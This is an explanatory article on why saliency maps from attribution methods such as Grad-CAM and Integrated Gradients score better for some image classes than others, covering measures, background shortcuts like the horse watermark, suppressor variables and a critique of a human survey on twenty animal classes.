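# Why saliency maps are clearer for some image categories than for others

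## What a saliency map shows and what makes one clear

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every category, or class, that it has learned to recognise. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A classifier for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, chooses among 1,000 classes. The scores don't show which parts of the picture they were based on. A saliency map is a heat map over the image that shows how much each region contributed to the score for one class. The procedure that computes it is called an attribution method. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in their models, and clinicians often see them beside a model's reading of a scan (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*).

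Saliency maps are better for some classes than for others, even with the same classifier and attribution method. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, asked people to pick out the map that belonged to the animal in a photograph. Participants did better overall with giant pandas and tigers than with humpback whales and polar bears. Such a difference can come from how the maps are produced or from how "better" is defined, so explaining it requires understanding both.

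### How attribution methods work

The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A neural network is far more complicated, but for images very close to a given one, a weighted sum approximates its score, and the weights of that sum are the gradient. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value among the colour channels. This requires only a single backward pass through the network, and the map has the same resolution as the image.

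In practice such maps look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed that the gradient can change sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. To reduce the speckle, they add random noise to the picture many times, compute a map for each noisy copy and average the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values generally worked well, and using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They left open whether the speckle was a fault of the gradient method. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case a smoother map would be less accurate.

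Plain gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, usually a black image, and fades in the real picture along a straight path. It averages the gradients along the path and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. The contributions then add up exactly to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. However, Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map that multiplies by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black counts as zero. Such a map therefore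 puts classes of dark objects at a disadvantage, whatever the classifier does.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works near the end of a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image. At that stage the network has produced a stack of small grids, each showing where some visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its effect on the class score, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Software then smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so the map shows coarse regions rather than the fine pixel detail of gradient methods.

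That coarseness affects some classes more than others. A map cannot show detail finer than one cell, so the number of cells an object occupies limits how precisely a map can mark it, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. When they combined layers with finer grids, the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. Newer architectures such as vision transformers can also have this problem, because they cut an image into patches before processing it. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports maps for one such model on a grid of 14 by 14 patches.

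Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Where the probability drops, the covered region mattered. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball". The method requires one run of the model per position, and larger squares or steps make the map coarser. Saporta and colleagues moved a 40-pixel square in 40-pixel steps over X-rays 320 pixels wide, producing an eight-by-eight grid.

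### Localisation, faithfulness and usefulness

A person who calls a map clear may mean that it has good localisation, which is how well the highlighted area matches the object or finding that people have outlined. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, whether or not that is the object. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) strictly defines a faithful map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. Usefulness is how much the map helps a person do a stated task, such as predicting the model's answer.

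In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in 20 classes. Both detected boats reasonably well, with average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's maps for "boat" followed the outline of the vessel, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested both on a picture of a shipwreck on dry land. The shape of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network, while the Fisher vector classifier scored the picture strongly against "boat" and labelled it "aeroplane".

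The map of the water is therefore faithful to its classifier, although it localises badly. Its usefulness depends on the task. It would help someone deciding whether to trust this classifier in a dry dock, but not someone who wants boats outlined. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that a map can also be well localised but unfaithful, when it marks the target while the model relies on surroundings that tend to accompany the target.

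Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the image and measuring how the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with occlusion results on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM's ranking of regions correlated with the occlusion ranking at 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this test, but the agreement was weak, since a perfect match would be 1. To test usefulness, they showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. Workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points when the maps combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and by 1.00 when they used guided backpropagation alone.

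Better localisation does not always make a saliency map more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans, then trained it again with an extra term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose brightest point lay inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, but of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

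In Akter and colleagues' results, whether gliomas or pituitary tumours have the clearer maps depends on the measure. Under ordinary training, the network was about 95% accurate on both. The map's brightest point lay inside the tumour for 25% of gliomas but only 7% of pituitary tumours. However, the pituitary maps scored far better than the glioma maps on both tests that remove the highest-ranked regions, and far worse on a third test that restores the regions one after another.

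### Measures of localisation

Two of the common measures compare areas, so they first need a cut-off that turns the heat map into a solid shape. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum. Saporta and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the shape and the human outline share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the outline covers 100 pixels, the map's shape covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In this example it is 100/250, or 0.4. Both scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and they always rank maps of the same image in the same order.

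Neither score shows what kind of error a map makes. If a second map covers the whole 100-pixel outline and 300 pixels of background, its IoU is 100/400, or 0.25, and its Dice score is 200/500, or 0.4. The first map got the same scores while covering only half the object.

Hit rate, also known as the pointing game, is the fraction of images in which the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the object's outline. It doesn't take shape into account, so it suits coarse maps better, but it favours classes of large objects by chance alone. A point placed at random has a 50% chance of landing inside an object that fills half the picture, and a 2% chance of landing inside one that fills a fiftieth of it.

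The two kinds of measure can give opposite results for the same image. Saporta and colleagues show an X-ray with fluid around the lung where the map scored a hit even though the IoU was only 0.078. In another X-ray, two outlines overlapped well, with an IoU of 0.682, but the single chosen point was a miss.

### Class-dependent quality and class sensitivity

A saliency method has class-dependent quality if, for a given model, its maps score better on some classes than on others by a stated measure. For example, Grad-CAM would have class-dependent quality if its maps averaged an IoU of 0.6 on pandas and 0.2 on whales. This differs from class sensitivity, which is whether the map for a single image changes when a different class is explained. In a picture with a monkey and a spoon, Smilkov and colleagues expect the map for "monkey" to concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the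 spoon.

Some methods fail this test badly. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for either animal, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for one class and the dog for the other. They also showed 43 online workers images containing objects from two classes, each with a map for one of the two, and asked which class the map was for. Workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% with the two methods combined.

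A method can have one property without the other. An insensitive method may still localise well on photographs that contain a single prominent object, and it may do better on classes whose photographs are simpler. Tests that ask people to match a map to its class don't separate these properties, since a participant can go wrong either because the map is poor or because the maps for several classes look alike.

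### What a poor map can mean

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that would tell good attribution methods from bad ones, but every test they thought of failed to separate faults in the method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the image. They turned instead to mathematical properties that a method ought to satisfy.

Saporta and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models and two hypothetical saliency methods. Both models classify perfectly, but the good model relies on the relevant part of the image, while the bad one relies on something that merely accompanies the disease. Only the good method reflects what the model relies on. If the maps miss the disease, a good method may have exposed a bad model, which is the purpose of these methods. Alternatively, a bad method may have been applied to a good model, which Saporta and colleagues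 call the "nightmare scenario" because someone may then reject a sound model. Or both may be bad. The localisation score is equally low in all three cases, and they conclude that saliency methods should not be used to judge whether a model attends to the right place.

Even a map that scores highly and falls squarely on the object can contain almost no information about why the model picked its answer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps computed from a network's internal activations alone barely changed when they scrambled the part of the network that chooses between classes.

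Comparing classes under the same model and saliency method doesn't show which of the two makes a map unclear, because both can work better for some classes than for others. The Fisher vector classifier that identified boats by the water did respond to the bodies of aeroplanes, with the sky as added support. Saliency methods also vary by class: a coarse grid is worse for small objects, and a black baseline is worse for dark ones. For the pituitary tumours, earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in this set of scans can be predicted from information outside it, such as the surrounding anatomy. The hit rate of 7% may therefore accurately reflect a network that relies on the anatomy, or Grad-CAM may simply do badly on these tumours. Akter and colleagues leave the question open because their data can't settle it.

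The score used to judge the maps can also produce a difference between classes, even when neither the model nor the method is the cause. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) computed a wide range of quality measures on eight datasets. They found that the measures seem to capture different underlying properties, and that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. So a measure may well behave differently on two classes within the same dataset. Faithfulness tests also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the map, such as how large the altered patches are and what replaces them.

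The other is the human outline used as the reference. People mostly agree on the outline of a cat or a stop sign, but radiologists have to judge where the edges of a disease are. When Saporta and colleagues compared outlines by two separate groups of radiologists, the highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. A map that copied one group's outlines exactly would average no more than that against the other's, and less for findings with vaguer edges. Photographs of animals have a related problem, because a map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, as Simonyan and colleagues warned. If a network recognises an animal by its face, and the face takes up a fifth of the outlined body, a map that marks the face perfectly has an IoU of 0.2.

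## Why the evidence for a class can lie outside the object

Image classifiers are trained with labels that identify what a photograph contains, such as a duck, but not which pixels belong to it. Anything in the picture that helps predict the label can become evidence for it, including the pond. How much a classifier relies on the background differs from class to class. Even a saliency method that perfectly identifies the evidence a classifier used can therefore produce maps that fit the objects in one class but extend into the background in another.

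### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM starts from the class score, y, which is the network's output for one class before it turns its scores into probabilities. It also uses the stack of grids, or channels, in the last convolutional layer. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions in a grid. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map in four steps:

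1. Find the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every channel and position, which is how fast the class score rises as that value rises.
2. Average the gradients within each channel to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. At each position, multiply every channel's value by the channel's weight and add up the results: Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j).
4. Replace negative totals with zero.

The last step removes negative regions because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without this step, localisation error on ImageNet, which also counts wrong labels, rose from 60% to 75%. But the step also hides evidence against the class, so a dark area in the finished map may have had no effect on the score or may have lowered it.

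In some networks, the map before step 4 is an exact breakdown of the score. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, uses a network that averages each channel over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. If wₖ is the class's weight for channel k, then

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ [(1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)].

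Both sides add up the same products in a different order. The expression in square brackets is one position's contribution to the score, and these contributions add up to y, apart from any constant the network adds. Grad-CAM produces the same values because raising Aₖ(i, j) by one unit raises y by wₖ/Z at every position, so the average gradient in step 2 is also wₖ/Z.

In networks with more complicated final layers, the breakdown isn't exact, because the weights only approximate how the later layers respond. Even in the simple network, each position draws on a patch of the picture that can be much larger than one grid cell, so a bright cell beside a duck may be bright partly because of the duck.

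### An example with two channels

Suppose a network has one channel that responds to bird bodies and another that responds to water. The class "duck" has a weight of 2 for the body channel and 1.5 for the water channel. The class "goose" has weights of 2 and 0.1, because its training photographs show grass as often as water. The table gives the result for three kinds of patch, without the constant factor 1/Z.

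| Patch | Body channel | Water channel | Contribution to "duck" | Contribution to "goose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feet | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Water | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

No cut-off keeps the duck's feet and removes the water, because the water scores twice as high as the feet. Any cut-off between 0.08 and 0.6 separates the goose from its surroundings. The method, the network and the channel values are the same for both birds, so the difference comes only from the class weights.

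The effect on the scores depends on the measure. Suppose that each picture has ten positions: four of body, one of feet and five of water. With a cut-off at 15% of the maximum, as Selvaraju and colleagues used, the duck's map keeps all ten positions and has an IoU of 0.5, while the goose's map has an IoU of 1. With a cut-off at 65%, the same maps keep only the body and both have an IoU of 0.8, so the gap between the classes disappears. The hit rate is also the same for both classes, because the brightest point in each map lies on the body. The duck's brightest point would move off the bird only if its weight for water exceeded 2.5.

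The duck's map is nevertheless faithful. Its contributions add up to 14.6, of which the water supplies 6, or 41%.

### When a cut-off can recover the object

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, state the general condition. They study how well models can locate objects after training on image labels alone. They treat a picture as a collection of patches, each showing one kind of thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. They also assume an ideal scoring rule that gives each patch the true probability that the picture is of a duck, given what the patch shows.

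Under these assumptions, a single cut-off can recover the exact object if and only if every object patch is at least as strong evidence for the class as every background patch. If this condition holds, a cut-off at the highest background score works, except for ties, which the assumptions make negligible. If some cut-off works, every object patch scores at or above it and every background patch scores below it, so the condition holds. When the condition fails, a larger network or more photographs of the same kind would not help, because the scoring rule is already perfect.

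In Choe and colleagues' example, the condition fails because water is stronger evidence for a duck than a duck's feet are. By Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more common a kind of patch is in duck photographs than in other photographs. Their explanation, that duck photographs contain far more water than feet, doesn't quite match what their formula implies.

Suppose half of all photographs show ducks. Feet fill 1% of the patches in duck photographs and, because other birds have similar feet, 0.5% of the patches in the rest. Water fills 40% of the patches in duck photographs and 5% in the rest. The probability of a duck is then 0.67 given a patch of feet and 0.89 given a patch of water, so any cut-off that keeps the feet also keeps the water. If empty lakes replace some of the photographs without ducks, so that water fills 30% of the patches in that group, the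 probability given water falls to 0.57, and a cut-off can keep the feet and exclude the water. Water is still 40 times as common as feet in the duck photographs. If no other animal had feet like a duck's, a single foot would prove that the picture showed a duck, however rarely feet appeared.

Choe and colleagues propose two remedies, which are adding photographs of lakes without ducks and adding photographs of ducks with visible feet. A real network may also give rare features too little weight because it has seen few examples, but the proof does not cover such failures of learning.

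The strength of background evidence therefore depends on which other classes the network has to tell apart. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found this pattern in the Fisher vector classifier that recognises boats by the water. They divided the average positive heat per pixel outside the objects' boxes by the average inside. The ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes and low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Their explanation is that all three vehicles appear in streets, so a street doesn't help to tell them apart. They note that the ratio is only a rough measure, because the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle also contains a lot of sky.

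Choe and colleagues' experiments fit the theory, though they don't test it class by class. They compared CAM with five later methods, most of which try to make the map cover more of the object. When every method had the same number of outlined images for tuning, none improved much on CAM. Much of the reported progress had come from differences in tuning, including the choice of cut-off. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that localisation performance dropped significantly when they chose models and cut-offs without hand-drawn boxes. Boxes supply information that labels lack, but a cut-off that suits most classes can still be wrong for the duck.

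### The horse and the watermark

Evidence outside the object can be unrelated to the object's usual surroundings. In PASCAL VOC, about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag, usually in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier had learned to use it. They made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through a model and divides it among the inputs at each stage. For one horse photograph, the map highlighted little besides the tag.

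They checked the map by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". They also tested a neural network, whose prediction and map barely changed when they removed the tag. Accuracy scores did not reveal this difference, since average precision for horses was 80% for the Fisher vector classifier and 82% for the network.

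The classifier relied on the tag for only some of its "horse" pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps for "horse" by similarity and found four strategies: recognising the horse and rider, recognising the tag in upright pictures, recognising it in wide pictures, and recognising hurdles and other signs of a riding event. Maps can therefore vary in quality within a class as well as between classes, and an average hides this. The neural network used a shortcut for aeroplanes, recognising some of them by the plain blue strips that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

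### Inputs that cancel noise

The copyright tag is a confounder. It has no real connection with horses, but in this dataset it carries information about the class. A suppressor variable carries no information about the class, but the model still gives it weight because it helps remove noise from another input that is informative.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. The class z is either 1 or −1. One input, x₁ = z + η, is the class plus noise, and the other, x₂ = η, is the same noise alone. By itself, x₂ predicts the class no better than guessing, but the model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly.

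Suppose x₁ is the colour of a fish and x₂ is the colour of the water around it, both tinted by the same light. If z is −1 and the tint is 1.5, then x₁ is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the fish's colour alone indicates the wrong species. Subtracting the tint, which the model can get from x₂, gives −1, the right answer. The model has to use the water's colour to identify the fish, even though both species live in the same water.

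A gradient map gives the two inputs equal importance, because their weights are 1 and −1. Wilming and colleagues show that x₂ also scores as important on a test of faithfulness, because removing it puts the noise back and makes the predictions worse. One method they examined avoids this by measuring how each input varies with the model's output. Here the output is z, which is unrelated to the noise, so x₂ gets zero.

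With Grad-CAM, a suppressor can affect two classes in opposite ways. Suppose that the fish and the water occupy separate positions in the grid, and that the score is x₁ − x₂ for species A and x₂ − x₁ for species B. With a tint of 1.5, a fish of species A has x₁ = 2.5. The fish contributes 2.5 to its class score and the water contributes −1.5. Grad-CAM removes the negative values, so only the fish is bright in the map. A fish of species B has x₁ = 0.5, so the fish contributes −0.5 and the water contributes 1.5, and only the water is bright. The network classifies both species perfectly, but the map locates the fish only for species A.

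Whether heat on a suppressor is a mistake depends on what the map is for. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so by their definition the heat is an error. Someone who wants to know what the model used should expect the water to be highlighted, because the model uses it. But the map looks the same in either case. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods that give importance to suppressors therefore cannot answer questions about confounding.

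Simulations show that the problem also affects methods other than gradients. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that a wide range of methods, including LRP, assigned importance to suppressors. It is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect maps of real photographs, and the effect may differ considerably between applications.

### Heat on whatever stands out

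In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the horse watermark shows that attribution methods reveal what a model has learned, as people usually conclude. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks on three versions of them. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

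The networks trained on the uneven version learned to use the mark. Their AUROC (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.92 on test pictures with the same uneven pattern, but 0.79 on pictures where the mark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both.

The watermark was not much brighter in the maps of networks that relied on it, as it should have been if maps showed what a network had learned. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. For Integrated Gradients on marked cat pictures, this ratio was 1.89 after uneven training, 1.72 after balanced training and 2.44 for networks that had never seen a watermark. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the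 ratio, and the type of training (uneven or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%.

A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, also gave the watermark a high ratio. Clark and colleagues conclude that importance mainly reflects how strongly a feature stands out in the test picture. They also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. Accuracy was almost the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it.

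This weakens the horse case as evidence for attribution methods, but editing the pictures changed the classifier's answers, which shows that the classifier relied on the tag. The neural network's map had little heat on the tag, so a conspicuous mark does not always attract heat. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two models, so some of the difference between the maps may come from the method.

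The experiment is stronger evidence about whether maps show what a network has learned than about whether they are faithful, because a watermark can affect a network that has never seen one. The networks trained without marks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had marks, so some of the heat on the mark may correctly show that it affected their output. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether importance counted for or against a class, used only one fairly small type of network in this experiment, and did not test Grad-CAM.

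In a side result, the mark often received more importance in cat pictures than in dog pictures, even when it was equally common in both. The edge detector showed the same difference, with ratios of 1.79 for cats and 1.58 for dogs. Since the edge detector does not use class information, the difference in its results must come from the pictures.

### Predictions

The theory predicts that maps will highlight the background most for classes whose setting few other classes share. Changing that setting should also hurt recognition of those classes most. Parts of an animal that photographs seldom show, because the animal changes its pose or stands in water, should tend to stay dark. Classes that share most of their visible features may have maps that highlight the same places.

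The gaps should usually be larger for measures that compare areas than for hit rate, which falls only when part of the background scores higher than the strongest part of the object. Maps should also be harder to match with human choices for scenes that no single object defines. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that convolutional networks rely heavily on the overall structure of a scene, sometimes more than on the object.

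None of this shows how large the differences will be. Choe and colleagues' condition is either met or not, so a class fails it even when only the feet score too low and the map covers the rest of the bird well. The channels of a real network also aren't labelled "body" and "water", so nobody can tell just by looking at them which classes will fail.

A pond can also be bright on the map for several reasons. The map alone doesn't show which one applies, but replacing the pond with a neutral background can help. If the pond is evidence for "duck", the duck score should fall. If it is a suppressor, the score should become less reliable across many pictures but need not fall on average. If the pond is bright only because it stands out, the score should change little.

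## A survey that scored nine methods on twenty animals

Samuel and colleagues asked people to judge maps from nine attribution methods, and broke the results down by animal as well as by method. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, on 20 classes from Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs. It classified 96.6% of the photographs correctly. For a separate task, they trained the same network design to recognise the 200 species in Caltech-UCSD Birds, which it did with 73.0% accuracy.

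Five of the nine methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and Grad-CAM. Of the other four, contrastive excitation backprop passes evidence back through the network, counting evidence for the chosen class as positive and evidence for all other classes as negative. FullGrad adds information from the network's intermediate layers to the gradient at the input. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for the image with its output for a reference image and passes the difference back. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values, which in game theory measure how much each player contributes to a shared result.

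### The three tasks

The participants knew about AI and machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Each survey had 24 questions and received about 20 to 25 responses.

In the map-matching task, people saw a photograph of an animal with four maps, one for each of the network's four top-ranked classes. They had to pick the map for the animal's true class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The task measures localisation and class sensitivity together, and a faithful map can score poorly, for example if it highlights the sea because the network uses the sea to recognise whales.

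The misclassification task used photographs the network got wrong. People saw the maps for the true class and the predicted class side by side, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the maps justified the mistake.

In the bird task, people saw five correctly classified photographs of one species, each with its map. They rated how strongly they agreed that the maps focused on the same parts of the bird, again from 1 to 5.

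### Scores by method

| Method | Map matching (% correct) | Misclassification (mean rating) | Birds (mean rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 35.8 | 3.15 | 3.92 |
| Plain gradients | 31.7 | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 23.7 to 31.7 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 23.7 to 31.7 | 3.19 | 3.71 |
| DeepLIFT | 23.7 to 31.7 | 3.13 | 3.36 |
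| GradientSHAP | 23.7 to 31.7 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| FullGrad | 23.7 | 3.36 | 4.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.2 | 3.11 | 3.82 |

Even with Grad-CAM, the best method for map matching, people chose a wrong map more often than the right one. With FullGrad and Integrated Gradients, they did no better than guessing. Those two scores are slightly below 25%, but if each method received 24 answers from each of 20 to 25 people, guessing alone would often produce scores up to 4 points away from 25%.

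Samuel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and contrastive excitation backprop benefited from highlighting broad regions, and that the fine detail of the other maps may have hindered people. They add that the usefulness of Grad-CAM's result is uncertain, which seems right because guessing is an easy standard to beat. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with people, found that saliency maps rarely improved people's own classification of images. In difficult tasks, the maps helped only in comparison with a very weak baseline, such as random guessing.

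Grad-CAM came last in the bird task. FullGrad came first by a wide margin, with 61% of its ratings at "strongly agree", although it was close to the bottom for map matching. FullGrad may mark the whole animal whichever class it is explaining. Its maps would then look consistent across birds, but all four would look alike in the map-matching task. Samuel and colleagues did not test whether FullGrad does this.

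High ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings of explanations from 24 annotators, who also preferred FullGrad. The correlation between these ratings and several perturbation tests of faithfulness never rose above about 0.11.

### The best and worst animals

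Samuel and colleagues present the results by animal in two coloured grids, with a row for each method and a column for each animal. In the map-matching task, accuracy was better overall for the giant panda, gorilla and tiger than for the humpback whale, polar bear and rhinoceros.

The results were partly the same in the misclassification task. Gorilla and tiger again did well, and humpback whale and rhinoceros again did badly, this time along with pig. Samuel and colleagues conclude that explainability differs between classes.

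The repetition is their best evidence for this. The network misclassified only 3.4% of the animal photographs, so the two tasks probably used mostly different pictures. If the animals had been in random order in the misclassification task, there would be about a 1 in 63 chance that its two best were both among the three best in map matching, and about a 1 in 22 chance that at least two of its three worst were among the three worst in map matching.

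These odds are rough because they assume that the named animals were exactly the highest and lowest. Samuel and colleagues picked the animals by the shade of their columns and may have mentioned some because they repeated. Each question in the misclassification task also involves two animals, the true one and the predicted one, and Samuel and colleagues don't specify which determines the column.

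### The suggested causes

Samuel and colleagues did not test why the methods did better on some animals than on others. When explaining their choice of datasets, they mention three features of the photographs that could matter: many have similar backgrounds, some of the animals look alike, and the animals appear in varied positions and surroundings, and from varied angles and distances.

Their example of similar animals is the bobcat and the tiger. Tigers had some of the best results in both tasks, which suggests that resemblance wasn't the main problem, though it could still be a cause for other animals. Resemblance might not have affected the tiger questions at all, since a bobcat map would appear there only if the network ranked "bobcat" among its four most likely answers.

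Distinctive backgrounds could explain the results for the humpback whale in the sea and the polar bear on ice. This explanation fits the pig and the rhinoceros less well, because many animals live on farms or grassland, though that depends on which other animals were among the 20. If distinctive backgrounds do lead to poor results, giant pandas should have done badly too, because they are often photographed among bamboo.

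Another possibility is that animals with striking markings get clearer maps. Tigers and pandas have bold patterns, while whales, polar bears, rhinoceroses and pigs are mostly one colour. This would agree with Clark and colleagues' finding that heat tends to follow whatever stands out in a picture. But gorillas are also mostly one colour, and their maps scored well. With only seven named animals, it is easy to find an explanation that fits most of them.

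Ratings were higher in the bird task than in the misclassification task for every method except Grad-CAM, which scored the same in both. Samuel and colleagues note that the bird photographs show birds in very few ways, mainly perched or flying. This narrow range of poses may explain the higher ratings, but the two tasks also used different photographs and separately trained networks. People also answered different questions, about pictures that the network had classified correctly in the bird task and incorrectly in the other. Any of these differences could have raised the ratings. Isolating the effect of pose would require changing the pose while keeping everything else the same.

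### How much 24 questions can show

Samuel and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests for the animals. They also don't explain how they divided the methods, animals and photographs among the surveys. If each method had its own survey of 24 questions, and all 20 animals appeared in it, at least 16 of the animals would have had only one photograph.

The survey used one photograph per animal, so its results cannot separate the effect of the animal from the effect of the photograph. Grad-CAM might do badly on "rhinoceros" because the rhinoceros in its one photograph was far away or partly behind a tree. Asking more people would not solve this, since they would all see the same photographs.

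The network could also have misclassified the picture. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) gave 50 people in each study a similar choice between four maps. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, people picked the map for the true species 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4% when it had not. On ImageNet the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. A single misclassified photograph could therefore lower an animal's score to the level of guessing. Samuel and colleagues don't say whether the map-matching task included any misclassified photographs.

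Averaging an animal's results over all nine methods helps only if the surveys used different photographs. If every survey used new ones, the average for whales depends on about 11 pictures, which is much better evidence than the one or two the surveys would otherwise share. But some of Grad-CAM's lead may then come from easier photographs.

The small number of people also makes the scores noisy. Each score for one animal and one method comes from 20 to 25 answers about one photograph, so its margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Averaging over the nine methods reduces this to about 6 points if the answers are independent. Even then, if all 20 animals were equally easy, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by more than 10 points, so we should expect a few light and dark columns by chance.

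The study is therefore a reason to investigate whether map quality depends on the class, but it is weak evidence about any particular animal. It is also unclear whether saliency maps for the same animals would score badly on other measures, because Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between people's choices and three measures of localisation.

### Later studies with people

Later studies have used more photographs or more people, but their main results don't include a score for each class with each method. In *Eye into AI* (Morrison, Jain and colleagues, 2023), 50 people played a game in which they guessed what a photograph showed from the parts that a method ranked highest. From the first part alone, 54% guessed correctly with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME, a method that alters patches of the image to see which ones affect the prediction. Each of the 39 photographs showed a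 different class, so the effect of the class again can't be separated from the effect of the individual photograph.

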